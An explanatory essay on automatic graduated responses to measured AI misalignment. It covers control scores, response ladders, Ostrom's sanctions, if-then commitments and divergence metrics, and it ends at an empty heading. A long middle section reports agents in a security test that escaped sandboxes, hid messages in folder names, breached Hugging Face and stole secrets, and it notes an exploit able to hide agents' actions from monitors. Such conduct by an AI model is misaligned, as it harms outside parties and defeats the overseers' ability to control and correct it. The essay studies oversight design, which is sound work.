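# Automatic graduated responses to measured AI misalignment: designs, precedents and risks

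## What an automatic graduated response is

An automatic graduated response is a standing rule that places stricter limits on an AI system as a measurement of its behaviour gets worse, without a vote or meeting. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one for military use. Eight surveillance drones, each run by an AI agent, watch a contested river crossing. An adversary feeds them falsified sensor data that point to a valuable target nearby, and three of the drones take the data as true. The commander orders all eight to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the spot. Throughout the mission, a monitoring program scores how well the operators control the formation, from 0 to 1 (the Control Quality Score). The score now drops to 0.58, and software confines all eight drones to actions that they can undo. If the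 score had fallen below 0.4, software would have cut the drones' tools as well.

The mission is an illustration with numbers Sahoo chose, not a trial. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans its own steps and uses tools to carry them out, often for long stretches without a fresh instruction. An older drone that flies between pre-set waypoints has no such goal to misread. An AI system is misaligned when its aims or conduct depart from what the people responsible for it intend. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes the company version of this problem, which is getting semi-autonomous agents, human or software, to serve the organisation's objectives rather than their own narrow interests.

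A monitor can measure divergence, the gap between how a system behaves and some reference, such as its instructions, its operator's judgement or its own past behaviour. It can't measure misalignment directly. Divergence that builds up gradually is called drift. Divergence and misalignment often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The drones diverged from their commander because someone had spoofed their sensors, so their divergence is weak evidence about their aims. An agent with bad aims might show no divergence for as long as it could tell that a monitor was running.

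### The six parts

Every automatic graduated response needs a *measurement*, which turns behaviour into a number or a category, and a *threshold*, the value at which something has to happen. A *trigger* is a threshold with a stated response. The *response ladder* is the set of responses, ordered from closer monitoring up to shutdown, each tied to a range of the measurement.

*Enforcement* is how a response takes effect. A message can ask an agent to stop using a tool, or a permission system can refuse the agent's request to use it. Sahoo wants the limits placed in the software around the agent, out of reach of its planning, so that it cannot reason its way past them. *Override* is the power of a named person or body to stop or reverse a response. The *release rule* is the condition for lifting a restriction. In the drone example, the limits loosen after about five minutes, once the commander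 has reset the resistant drone's beliefs about the target and the score has risen to 0.71.

### Four degrees of automation

"Automatic" can mean many things. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and its divergence score crosses a threshold.

| Degree of automation | What follows on Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|
| Vote or management decision | The score goes into a report, and managers decide at their next meeting whether to do anything. |
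| Guided discretion | The score is public, and managers must meet within a day, decide, and give reasons, even for leaving the agent alone. |
| Default with override | The agent loses its payment tools in an hour unless the duty officer stops the change. |
| Self-executing response | Software withdraws the payment tools at once, and no person decides anything at the time. |

Guided discretion and default with override differ more than they appear to, because they lead to different outcomes when people do nothing. If a committee with guided discretion doesn't act, the agent keeps running and the committee has to explain why. With a default, the agent stays restricted unless the duty officer overrides it.

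A design can span several rows of the table. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recounts the single scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, with ten levels from full human control to full computer autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) broke the scale into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a monitor can gather and score information by itself, a person can choose the response, and software can then carry it out within a second. Software can also impose a restriction that only a person can lift.

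Sahoo's design mixes the degrees in this way. A falling score first alerts the commander, who decides how to respond. If the score falls below 0.6, the institutions involved must also hold a review to reconstruct the incident and determine who was accountable. The review's conclusions are not set in advance, so this step is close to guided discretion. A drone that has used up its allowance of irreversible actions pauses automatically until the commander re-authorises it. The restriction to reversible actions takes effect without a human decision.

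Shneiderman goes further and argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a designer can often have a lot of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the argument and names two failures: over-automation, where the machine does much and people control little, and over-control, where people control much and the machine does little. The claim needs qualifying for a self-executing response, because people may well control it when they set the threshold or release the restriction, but not when it fires.

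### Graduated sanctions in the commons

The idea that penalties should start small and rise has a better-documented source outside AI than within it. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them, although much of the theory of the time held that users would strip a shared resource unless an outside authority stopped them. She drew eight design principles from these communities. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which people who break a rule are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

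Her Japanese cases, drawn from Margaret McKean's research, show such a ladder of penalties. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the closed commons in pairs on horseback. An occasional offender might have to give the detective some cash or sake to keep. The village kept the illegal harvest and returned the offender's equipment and horses only after the offender paid a fine, which ranged from very low to very high depending on the offence and the offender's willingness to make amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment.

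In a later chapter, in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled that fifteen years of research on policing had taught her the standard view from the economics of crime, that a penalty must be large enough that the offence isn't worth the risk. Many of the first penalties she found were far too small for that, which puzzled her. She came to see a small fine as a way to inform the offender that somebody had noticed, and would probably notice other offenders too. This matters because most users follow the rules only if most others do. A heavy fine on someone in unusual trouble can instead make them resentful and less willing to comply.

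The people who applied these penalties also used a great deal of judgement. A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty intruders, including heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their fine was a donation to the village school. In Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone broke the rules, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they were confident that the trouble would pass. There was less tolerance in the village of Shiwa during a drought, when a single breach of a dike could do serious harm to others. All the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled the dikes together every night, because the guards faced the same temptation as everyone else.

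Ostrom's fourth principle is that monitors either use the resource themselves or are accountable to its users, who could easily dismiss a guard for slacking. In Valencia, the farmers on each canal elect the official who levies the fines. He must farm land on that canal himself, and he sits out the decision when the weekly water court hears a dispute from it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work draws the general lesson that insiders monitor and enforce better than outsiders, and that people are more likely to break rules imposed from outside or dictated by powerful insiders.

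Ostrom herself called the principles speculative in 1990. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong reports Michael Cox's count of 33 later studies that tested them. Of these, 73 per cent were moderately or highly supportive, and one was strongly negative. This is respectable support for the principles as a set in villages, fisheries and forests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of graduated sanctions, let alone show how they work without community members to apply them.

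An automatic ladder by itself reproduces only the rising steps. It has no inspector who can overlook a violation in a bad year, and the agents under it did not write the rules and cannot dismiss the monitor. Harré counts automatic trading halts as graduated sanctions in this tradition, but the resemblance is in the thresholds, since no one who knows the traders' circumstances considers them before a halt. The purpose of the response can also differ. A villager's fine is meant to make the offender more willing to comply next time, while cutting a drone's tools limits what it can do even if it learns nothing. A ladder for AI agents can aim at deterrence, containment or both, but Ostrom's evidence is almost entirely about deterrence.

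### How a growing penalty changes the choice

Harré works out the deterrent side in a small model. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and so end up worse off than if both had cooperated. He counts payoffs in years of jail, so lower is better, and gives each player a defection counter, *k*, which starts at zero and rises with each betrayal. A player who defects serves an extra λ*k* years, where λ (lambda) sets how severe the institution is. A player's own sentence then looks like this:

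| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 + λ*k* | 2 + λ*k* |

In both columns, defecting saves 1 − λ*k* years. When the counter *k* is zero, defecting saves a full year and is the better choice whatever the other player does. Once λ*k* exceeds 1, defecting adds time and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the penalty can start small as long as it grows enough. With λ = 0.4, the first defection saves 1 year, the second 0.6 and the third 0.2, but a fourth would add 0.2 years.

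Harré expects agents that look ahead, especially AI systems, to avoid running up the counter, but the payoffs alone don't ensure this. A high count has no effect on a player who stops defecting, so a player who knows λ and whose opponent does not retaliate should make the three profitable defections, saving 1.8 years in total, and then never defect again. To deter the first defection, the count must have some other consequence. In the villages, that consequence was a damaged reputation, because everyone would hear of the offence and the offender had to live among them.

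He also suggests letting the counter decay, so that an early mistake doesn't count against a player for ever. This is humane, and probably sensible for a fallible agent, but it lets a patient defector wait for the count to fall and start again. The game also makes every temptation the same size. If temptations differ, a calculating agent would do well to save its lightly punished defections for when it has the most to gain. This was the situation with Shiwa's dikes, where a lenient first step was too risky for the village. Finally, the counter in the model records every defection and nothing else, which can't be guaranteed of any monitor of a real AI system.

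### Delegation, manipulation and accountability

Objections to automatic responses center on three concerns, two of which arise in an exchange over *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. Its author, the engineer Rahul Chandel, wants software to enforce compliance rules at the speed at which AI systems act. A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and that building it into the system it governs shifts power from regulators to the people who maintain the code. Chandel replied that humans would write the rules and machines would only execute them, and that in high-stakes cases the system should halt and pass the matter to a person. His reply answers the fear that an AI would write its own rules, but leaves open the problem of delegation: who may decide in advance which cases are high-stakes, who gives them that authority,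 and who can revoke it. Halting is also itself a response, and sometimes a harmful one.

Manipulation of the measurements is a worry because when the response to a known number is fixed, anyone who can change the number can influence the response. An agent has reason to keep its score good, and an outsider may have reason to make it worse. Sahoo uses the term "denial-of-governance" for attacks that deliberately lower the score so that the system restricts itself. The river mission is close to an example, since an adversary used false sensor data to get eight drones confined without touching any of them.

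Accountability is harder to assign when nobody makes the decision to respond at the time. Managers who vote to cut off an invoice agent can explain their decision to an unpaid supplier. If software cut the agent off, the supplier might seek an explanation from whoever chose the measurement, set the threshold or built the enforcement, or from the duty officer who could have stopped it and didn't. Chandel proposes logging every governance decision and explaining it in plain English. The reader replied that a log does not guarantee accountability when decisions come faster than any human can audit them.

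## Rules fixed in advance against votes taken at the time

A rule fixed in advance leaves no chance to judge a case when it arises, and makes the result harder to explain afterwards. The argument for such rules is that votes are slow, that people who would lose out from a restriction resist it, and that a promise to act later may not be worth keeping when the time comes.

### Promises that lose their value

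In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem now called time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best when a government makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect anyone who does. Once there are houses on the plain, though, protecting them is worth the cost of the dams. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government builds the dams. It ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each of its decisions was the best available at the time.

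The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose the company promises to pause any training run in which the model tries to get past security controls, and a research team decides how carefully to design the training. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a careful team never sees such an attempt and a careless one always does.

| What happens | Worth to the company | Worth to the team |
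|---|---|---|
| Team is careful, no warning appears | 10 | 8 |
| Team is careless, warning appears, company carries on | 5 | 10 |
| Team is careless, warning appears, company pauses | 3 | 0 |

If managers decide when the warning arrives, they carry on, because that is worth 5 to the company and pausing is worth only 3. The team can predict this, so it skips the effort of being careful, and the company gets 5. If software stops the run automatically, the team gains nothing by being careless. It therefore takes care, no pause is needed, and the company gets 10.

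Real monitors also produce false alarms. If a share *p* of careful runs sets one off, and each of those pauses leaves the company with 3, the rule is worth 10 − 7*p* on average. That beats the 5 from deciding at the time as long as *p* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold is this high only because a pause does the company little harm here. If a pause left the company with a loss of 40, say because a rival took its customers, the rule would be worth having only if fewer than one careful run in ten set off a false alarm.

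The argument also depends on someone anticipating the response and changing course because of it. A research team can do that, but a model in the middle of training may not. In that case the rule does not deter the model, but it still stops the run when managers would have found a reason to continue.

### How long a vote takes

The ArbitrumDAO governs two blockchain networks. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation, which means that its members vote with digital tokens and software carries out many of their decisions. Under its constitution, a change to the networks' software typically takes at least 42 days. An informal poll runs for a week, followed by three days' notice and two weeks of voting. If the vote succeeds, the change waits eight days, passes from one blockchain to another over a period when others can challenge it, and then waits three more days. Spending decisions take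 at least 27 days. Much of the waiting is meant to give users who object time to withdraw their money.

A vote can also fail because too few people take part. In the ArbitrumDAO, a software change needs more votes for than against, and the votes in favour plus abstentions must come to at least half of all the tokens that owners have delegated for voting. This threshold cannot fall below 150 million tokens or rise above 450 million. *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, the proposal that introduced this way of counting, reports that over 70 per cent of delegated tokens took part at some points in 2025, while the next most active organisation of its kind reached close to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent turnout, a requirement of half would block every change.

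The ArbitrumDAO has a different procedure for emergencies. Token holders elect a Security Council of twelve, and any nine of them can change the software immediately. The council may use this power only in a true security emergency and must publish a full explanation afterwards. Token holders can vote to remove the power.

This speeds up the response without an automatic trigger, since nine people still have to agree that there is an emergency. Slow voting is therefore mainly a reason to let a few people act first and answer for it later. It justifies an automatic response only where the damage would happen before nine people could confer.

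### A vote on who has to go

It is hard to measure how much of people's resistance to a restriction comes from the burden it would place on them, because nobody can rerun a real vote with one detail changed. Researchers can do this with AI agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, in which five agents run a fishery and write the laws they live under.

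Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, for up to twelve rounds. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 can therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can supply only 28 a round, enough for exactly four agents.

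After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short programs. A law can cap catches, move resources between accounts or expel an agent. Before the vote, software runs the proposed law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again in every later round, which makes it fully self-executing. Rehm used eight language models from four providers and ran each five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition.

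When fish were plentiful, making laws seemed to help. The share of runs that reached the last round without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest lake, the share rose from zero to 2.5 per cent, or one run in forty.

Agents did propose expelling members. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named someone to be expelled made up 16.9 per cent of proposals, behind catch limits at 46.6 per cent and welfare measures at 29.5 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion laws passed, against 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Many were bad laws, since 91 of the 118 proposed in the harshest lake would have expelled two or more members at once, although a full lake could still feed four. Agents due for expulsion voted in favour 6 per cent of the time, but those who would have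 stayed did so only 18 per cent of the time, so self-interest explains at most part of the opposition.

Expulsion laws passed more often, about 7 per cent of the time, when the expulsion depended on a condition that had not yet arisen, because the preview then showed nobody leaving. To test whether the delay itself made the difference, Rehm took one such law from a game's record and changed its threshold so that it expelled an agent either at once or in a later round. The models then voted on the different versions, with everything else held the same.

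| What the preview showed | Ballots in favour |
|---|---|
| Expulsion now, agent named | 8.3% |
| Expulsion now, "1 agent" without a name | 15.0% |
| Expulsion later, agent named | 32.6% |
| Expulsion later, nobody named | 54.7% |

The 15 per cent comes from a follow-up in which the named and deferred versions scored almost the same as before (9.3 and 55 per cent). Most of the gain comes from the delay, which adds about 40 points when nobody is named. Leaving out the name raises approval by about 6 points for an immediate expulsion and 22 for a deferred one. Naming an agent mainly affects that agent's own vote. Approval fell by 38.6 points when the voter was named as the future victim and by 5.5 when somebody else was named.

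The voters understood what they were approving. They mentioned the expulsion in their stated reasons on two-thirds of the ballots on the deferred law, and on four-fifths when Rehm replaced the summary with the program's full code. Approval of both laws fell when voters saw the code, but the deferred law still got 35.4 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the immediate one.

A restriction therefore has a better chance of being adopted if it is proposed early, with a condition attached, before anyone knows whom it will affect. This is partly fair, because people who lack that knowledge can't bend the rule in their own favour. On the deferred ballots, the agents approved their own removal as readily as a stranger's. But some of that support depends on not knowing who the target is, and it disappears once the target is named. A research group that accepts a shutdown rule in January may feel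 that it never agreed to this when the rule is applied to its own project in June.

Rehm also tried replacing the vote with a single agent that could enact any valid law alone. Voters had been blocking expulsions, and now every expulsion law the agent proposed took effect. But the group did not get better laws or more fish, and survival without starvation rose only from 2.5 to 15 per cent, a difference of five runs that could be chance (p = .062). The agent also enacted slightly fewer laws than the majority had, so the result may reflect less law-making as well as concentrated power. Giving the models longer to reason instead raised survival to 27.5 per cent, as did a starting reserve of 100 units. With the reserve, ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members.

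Acting early may also matter. All seven runs with a first expulsion in the first three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six where it came in round six or later. This is only weak evidence, because healthier groups may make laws sooner.

These votes are a poor guide to human politics because a single added sentence could change them sharply. In the harshest lake, a sentence about duty to the community raised agents' willingness to accept their own expulsion to 91 per cent, while one about self-interest held it at 2.5 per cent. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 points. Telling them that the expelled agent would die lowered approval by only 10 points. A response ladder routinely gives warnings, which might make its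 last step easier to accept, although Rehm did not test one.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have made promises that rely on the same appeal, known as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, certain protections must be in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is guiding someone through the production and release of a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model could do that would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get the advice and that terrorists couldn't steal the model. Until then, the developer should not deploy or even store the model.

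Karnofsky thinks that people who expect such a capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept a commitment of this kind, since the sceptics expect it to require little more than testing. He is probably right, but the commitment has the same weakness as the deferred laws in the fishery, in that some people sign because they don't believe they will ever have to carry out the rest of it.

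By 2024 three leading developers had published frameworks along these lines. OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with protections in place. Anthropic defined levels with increasingly strict safeguards and pledged to pause if it couldn't meet them. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections but left itself to decide case by case which protection went with which capability, an approach closer to guided discretion than to a trigger. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies announced that they would have similar frameworks by the French summit in early 2025.

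Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

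This looks like time inconsistency. The pledge was easy to make while the condition was remote, but became hard to keep when competitors were close behind and would not stop. It could also be an honest correction of a rule that rested on wrong guesses about what competitors and governments would do. Outsiders can't easily tell which it is. Any rule that its author can repeal alone has this weakness, including the budget rules that legislatures have set for themselves and later repealed.

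OpenAI's threshold did lead to a response. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that on the night of 6 August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, judged the company's safeguards sufficient and said that it would release the model soon.

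The framework required a decision at a definite moment, which is valuable. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the protections were good enough, and it was already planning to change the framework while applying it. An automatic response would leave fewer of those judgements to the company that stands to lose from the response.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

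An if-then commitment of this kind depends on a model's capabilities, while a divergence trigger depends on its behavior, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best documented case of a company having to decide whether to stop AI agents because of their behavior.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that were supposed to have no internet connection. They could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it first to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandboxes. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material to help them with the test. The June and July dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging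 Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| What stopped | Event | Discovery | Decision | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | 26 June: agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory | 27 June: first alert. 5 July: second alert, after the server fails | 27 June: let the run continue. 5 July: take the server offline | 7 July |
| The research model behind most of the attack | 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 19 July: alert. 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 19 July: stop ExploitGym runs. 25 July: stop all training and use of the model | Case by case, under new restrictions |
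| Reinforcement learning on the latest models | The July attack, then the evidence about Astra | 20 July and 6 August | Two-week pause, with the largest run on hold for longer | 28 August for the largest run |
| The most capable models | September: a research model gets limited internet access | September | 20 September: pause | 1 October |

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, probably contributed to the problem. When OpenAI later reviewed the recorded reasoning of the model behind most of the attack, it found that the model had probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often during part of one training run. A trigger could have caught this drift, but only if someone had been measuring it at the time.

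By 26 May, agents in training runs had got onto the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. A rule that stopped any run after forbidden internet access would have been triggered more than six weeks before the attack, but only if the team's observation counted as a measurement, since no automatic alert went off.

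The case for an automatic trigger is strongest on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, although they had the alert and most of the explanation with two weeks to spare. An automatic response would have stopped the run that day.

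It might also have stopped many others. ExploitGym asks agents to attack computer systems, so alerts about suspicious activity are expected, and staff who see many harmless ones will reasonably let some go. A workable rule would have had to distinguish an agent that searched its assigned target from one that searched OpenAI's own network, which is easy to specify in hindsight. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their analysis to 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the June decision.

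An automatic trigger would have added little to the staff's response on 5 July. Within the day, they had taken the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The mistake was restarting the tests two days later. The staff had repaired the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. The agents found another flaw and were back on the internet on 8 July. A release rule that required only repairs to the known flaws would have let the tests resume just as early.

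A trigger would have had no alert to act on during the attack itself. OpenAI's list of key events contains none between the restart and 19 July. The company says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was testing the monitor against an attack it already knew about.

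At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. At 14:43 agents stole credentials and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine that ran the server, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. An automatic stop triggered by the alert would have come before the theft, even if the rule had given people half an hour to object. But staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so an automatic stop could not have targeted only the runs responsible. It would have had to stop everything that could reach the server.

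Stopping the model completely took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 29 July it found one more copy in use. An automatic response would have had the same problem, because software can only switch off copies it has a record of.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. The restart followed a harder test than in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. Some of them escaped and reached the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had separately found an exploit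 that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has moved some way towards fixed rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent message to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. People still do the pausing, so this is not quite a default with override, but doubt now counts in favour of stopping, whereas on 27 June it counted in favour of carrying on. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the message. It is also working on severity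 thresholds for misaligned behaviour in training, which would form a response ladder with immediate containment for the worst cases and correction during the run or before the next one for milder cases.

### What a rule can't foresee

The argument for discretion is that people write rules for the last incident. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it blocked the routes the agents had used. The agents then wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. A trigger written on 6 July to look for message files would have detected nothing, but a person who found thousands of folders with sentences for names might have wondered what was going on.

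A broader rule, such as "Stop any run that finds an unintended way out of its sandbox", would have worked better because it covers both methods. But a person or another model has to judge what counts as unintended, so much of the discretion moves from choosing the response to making the measurement. Broader rules also stop more runs that are harmless.

Rules are also only as reliable as the evidence behind them, which for AI is often poor. Karnofsky notes that a model may fail a test and then show the same dangerous ability when prompted differently or given more tools. It may also pass because it has memorised similar tasks. He proposes a buffer, meaning that the company acts when tests suggest a capability is near, without waiting for proof. This makes the company less likely to miss a danger but more likely to pause needlessly, and after several needless pauses it will want to change the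 rule.

OpenAI says that its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it covers. The company can reasonably want a person to check that a pause is worth the cost and delay.

On 27 June, though, staff did check. They had most of the facts and the discretion to deal with an unforeseen case, and they used that discretion to let the run continue. Discretion deserves most weight where a wrong stop does serious harm or where nobody could have described the danger beforehand. Neither condition applied here, because somebody could have foreseen that a test run might search the company's own network, and the run could have been paused for a day while staff found out why it had begun to do so.

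This is harder to say of an agent that customers depend on. OpenAI warns that the monitors on Astra will sometimes stop legitimate work, particularly long tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but when a business runs Astra through its own software, the task stops.

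## How divergence is measured

How often a monitor stops legitimate work depends largely on what it compares the system with. A company could compare what its invoice-paying agent did this week with what the agent did last month, what the finance director wants, what the written payment rules require, or what other invoice agents do. Each comparison misses misconduct that another would catch.

### What to compare the agent with

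An agent's own past is the easiest reference to obtain, since it takes only a record of what the agent did. But the past behavior may have been bad. If an agent has overpaid one supplier since its first day, the comparison misses the overpayment and counts it as divergence when the agent stops. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, applies this kind of comparison to software updates. Engineers send the same requests to the old and new versions and count how often the type of outcome differs, for example when one version answers and the other passes the request to a person. A difference is only a reason to inspect those requests, because the new outcome may be better. The count also misses changes within a type of outcome, such as when both versions approve a payment but the new one gets the amount wrong.

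The operator's intent is the reference closest to what people mean by alignment, but it is also the hardest to use, because somebody has to infer from an agent's conduct what it was trying to do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three AI judges to examine 600 records of agents exceeding their authorisation. The judges classed 97 per cent of the first violations as steps that helped with the assigned task. Their agreement on why the agents had failed scored 0.085, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human raters who graded agents' conduct for *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reached 0.469 on a similar scale. A system of graduated responses that punished bad aims more than honest mistakes would therefore depend on judgements on which even careful raters often disagree.

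Checking an agent's actions against a written policy avoids having to guess its aims. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats a policy as a function that scores how likely the agent's next proposed action is to break a rule, from 0 to 1. The function takes into account the agent's identity, everything it has done so far in the task, the proposed action and relevant facts about other agents. One policy in the paper scores an outgoing email by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If sensitivity runs up to 5 and the most sensitive file the agent has opened is level 3, the email scores 0.6. The agent's history matters because reading a database and sending an email can each be harmless alone but harmful in sequence. A policy misses whatever its author didn't foresee. The paper notes that it can also miss drift in which every step scores slightly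 below the threshold for intervention.

Comparing an agent with its peers can detect an outlier, but not a change that they all share. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation of 200 credit-scoring components that assessed applicants from two equally creditworthy groups, one of which had sparser credit records. Every component treated applicants with the same score alike, so each passed its own check throughout. But the same signal about losses made them all more cautious about uncertain scores, and the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. Comparing the components with one another would probably have revealed little, because they were all changing in the same way. The paper proposes comparing the whole population's decisions with a distribution that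 the bank has fixed in advance, which requires the bank to know what to expect.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Several of these designs reduce the comparison to a number with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Let *q* be the share of actions that went to each tool in the reference period, and *p* the share in the recent period. For each tool, take the recent share and multiply it by the natural logarithm of *p*/*q*. The divergence is the sum:

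D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose that the invoice agent's use of its three tools changes like this:

| Tool | Reference share *q* | Recent share *p* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up records | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1682 |
| Send messages | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1216 |
| Make payments | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1386 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0920 |

The result is about 0.09 nats (using natural logarithms) or 0.13 bits (using base 2). Identical proportions would give zero. The measure isn't symmetrical, and swapping the two periods gives 0.085. If the agent used a tool it had never used before, the result would be infinite, so designers usually start every tool's count slightly above zero.

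Whether a divergence of 0.09 is large depends on how many actions it was measured over. By a standard approximation, an agent that hasn't changed would reach this value by chance in about 16 per cent of windows of 20 actions, 1 per cent of windows of 50, and almost none of 200. A shorter window lets the monitor react sooner but makes the measurement noisier.

Even a reliable divergence of 0.09 is not enough to identify the cause. At the end of a quarter, more invoices fall due, so the agent spends more of its time on messages and payments, and its tool use moves to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If a fraudster tricked it into paying false invoices and writing to accomplices, its tool use could move to the same shares. Both changes would give 0.092, because the formula uses only the shares. If the agent instead made its usual number of payments to the wrong account, the divergence would be zero.

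Counting payments by recipient or amount would separate some of these cases. But each category would contain fewer actions, making the measurement noisier, and the designer would have to guess which categories will matter. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead looks for a cause by comparing paired runs of an agent to isolate the effect of one stored memory, which helps when there is a particular memory to suspect. It scores changes in the next action separately from changes in security or task success, since a different action may do no harm.

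### A baseline that keeps moving

A company whose work changes will want to update its baseline so that the alarm doesn't keep going off, but frequent updates can hide gradual drift. Suppose the company compares each week with the week before, and the invoice agent moves from the old shares to the new ones in twenty equal weekly steps. Each comparison gives a divergence of between 0.0002 and 0.0003 nats, far too small to trigger any practical threshold. The twenty readings add up to less than 0.005 nats, because halving a small change cuts its divergence to about a quarter, but the agent's final divergence from the original baseline is 0.092 nats.

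*RADE* has the same weakness where it compares each version of a system only with the one before. The obvious remedy is to compare the system with both a recent baseline, to catch sudden changes, and an old one, to catch slow drift. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues hold the expected distribution fixed during each evaluation and recommend keeping the earlier model for audit whenever somebody updates it. But the difference from an old baseline also includes every legitimate change, so somebody must eventually approve a new one. Whoever does so also accepts all the agent's drift up to that point.

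### RiskGate

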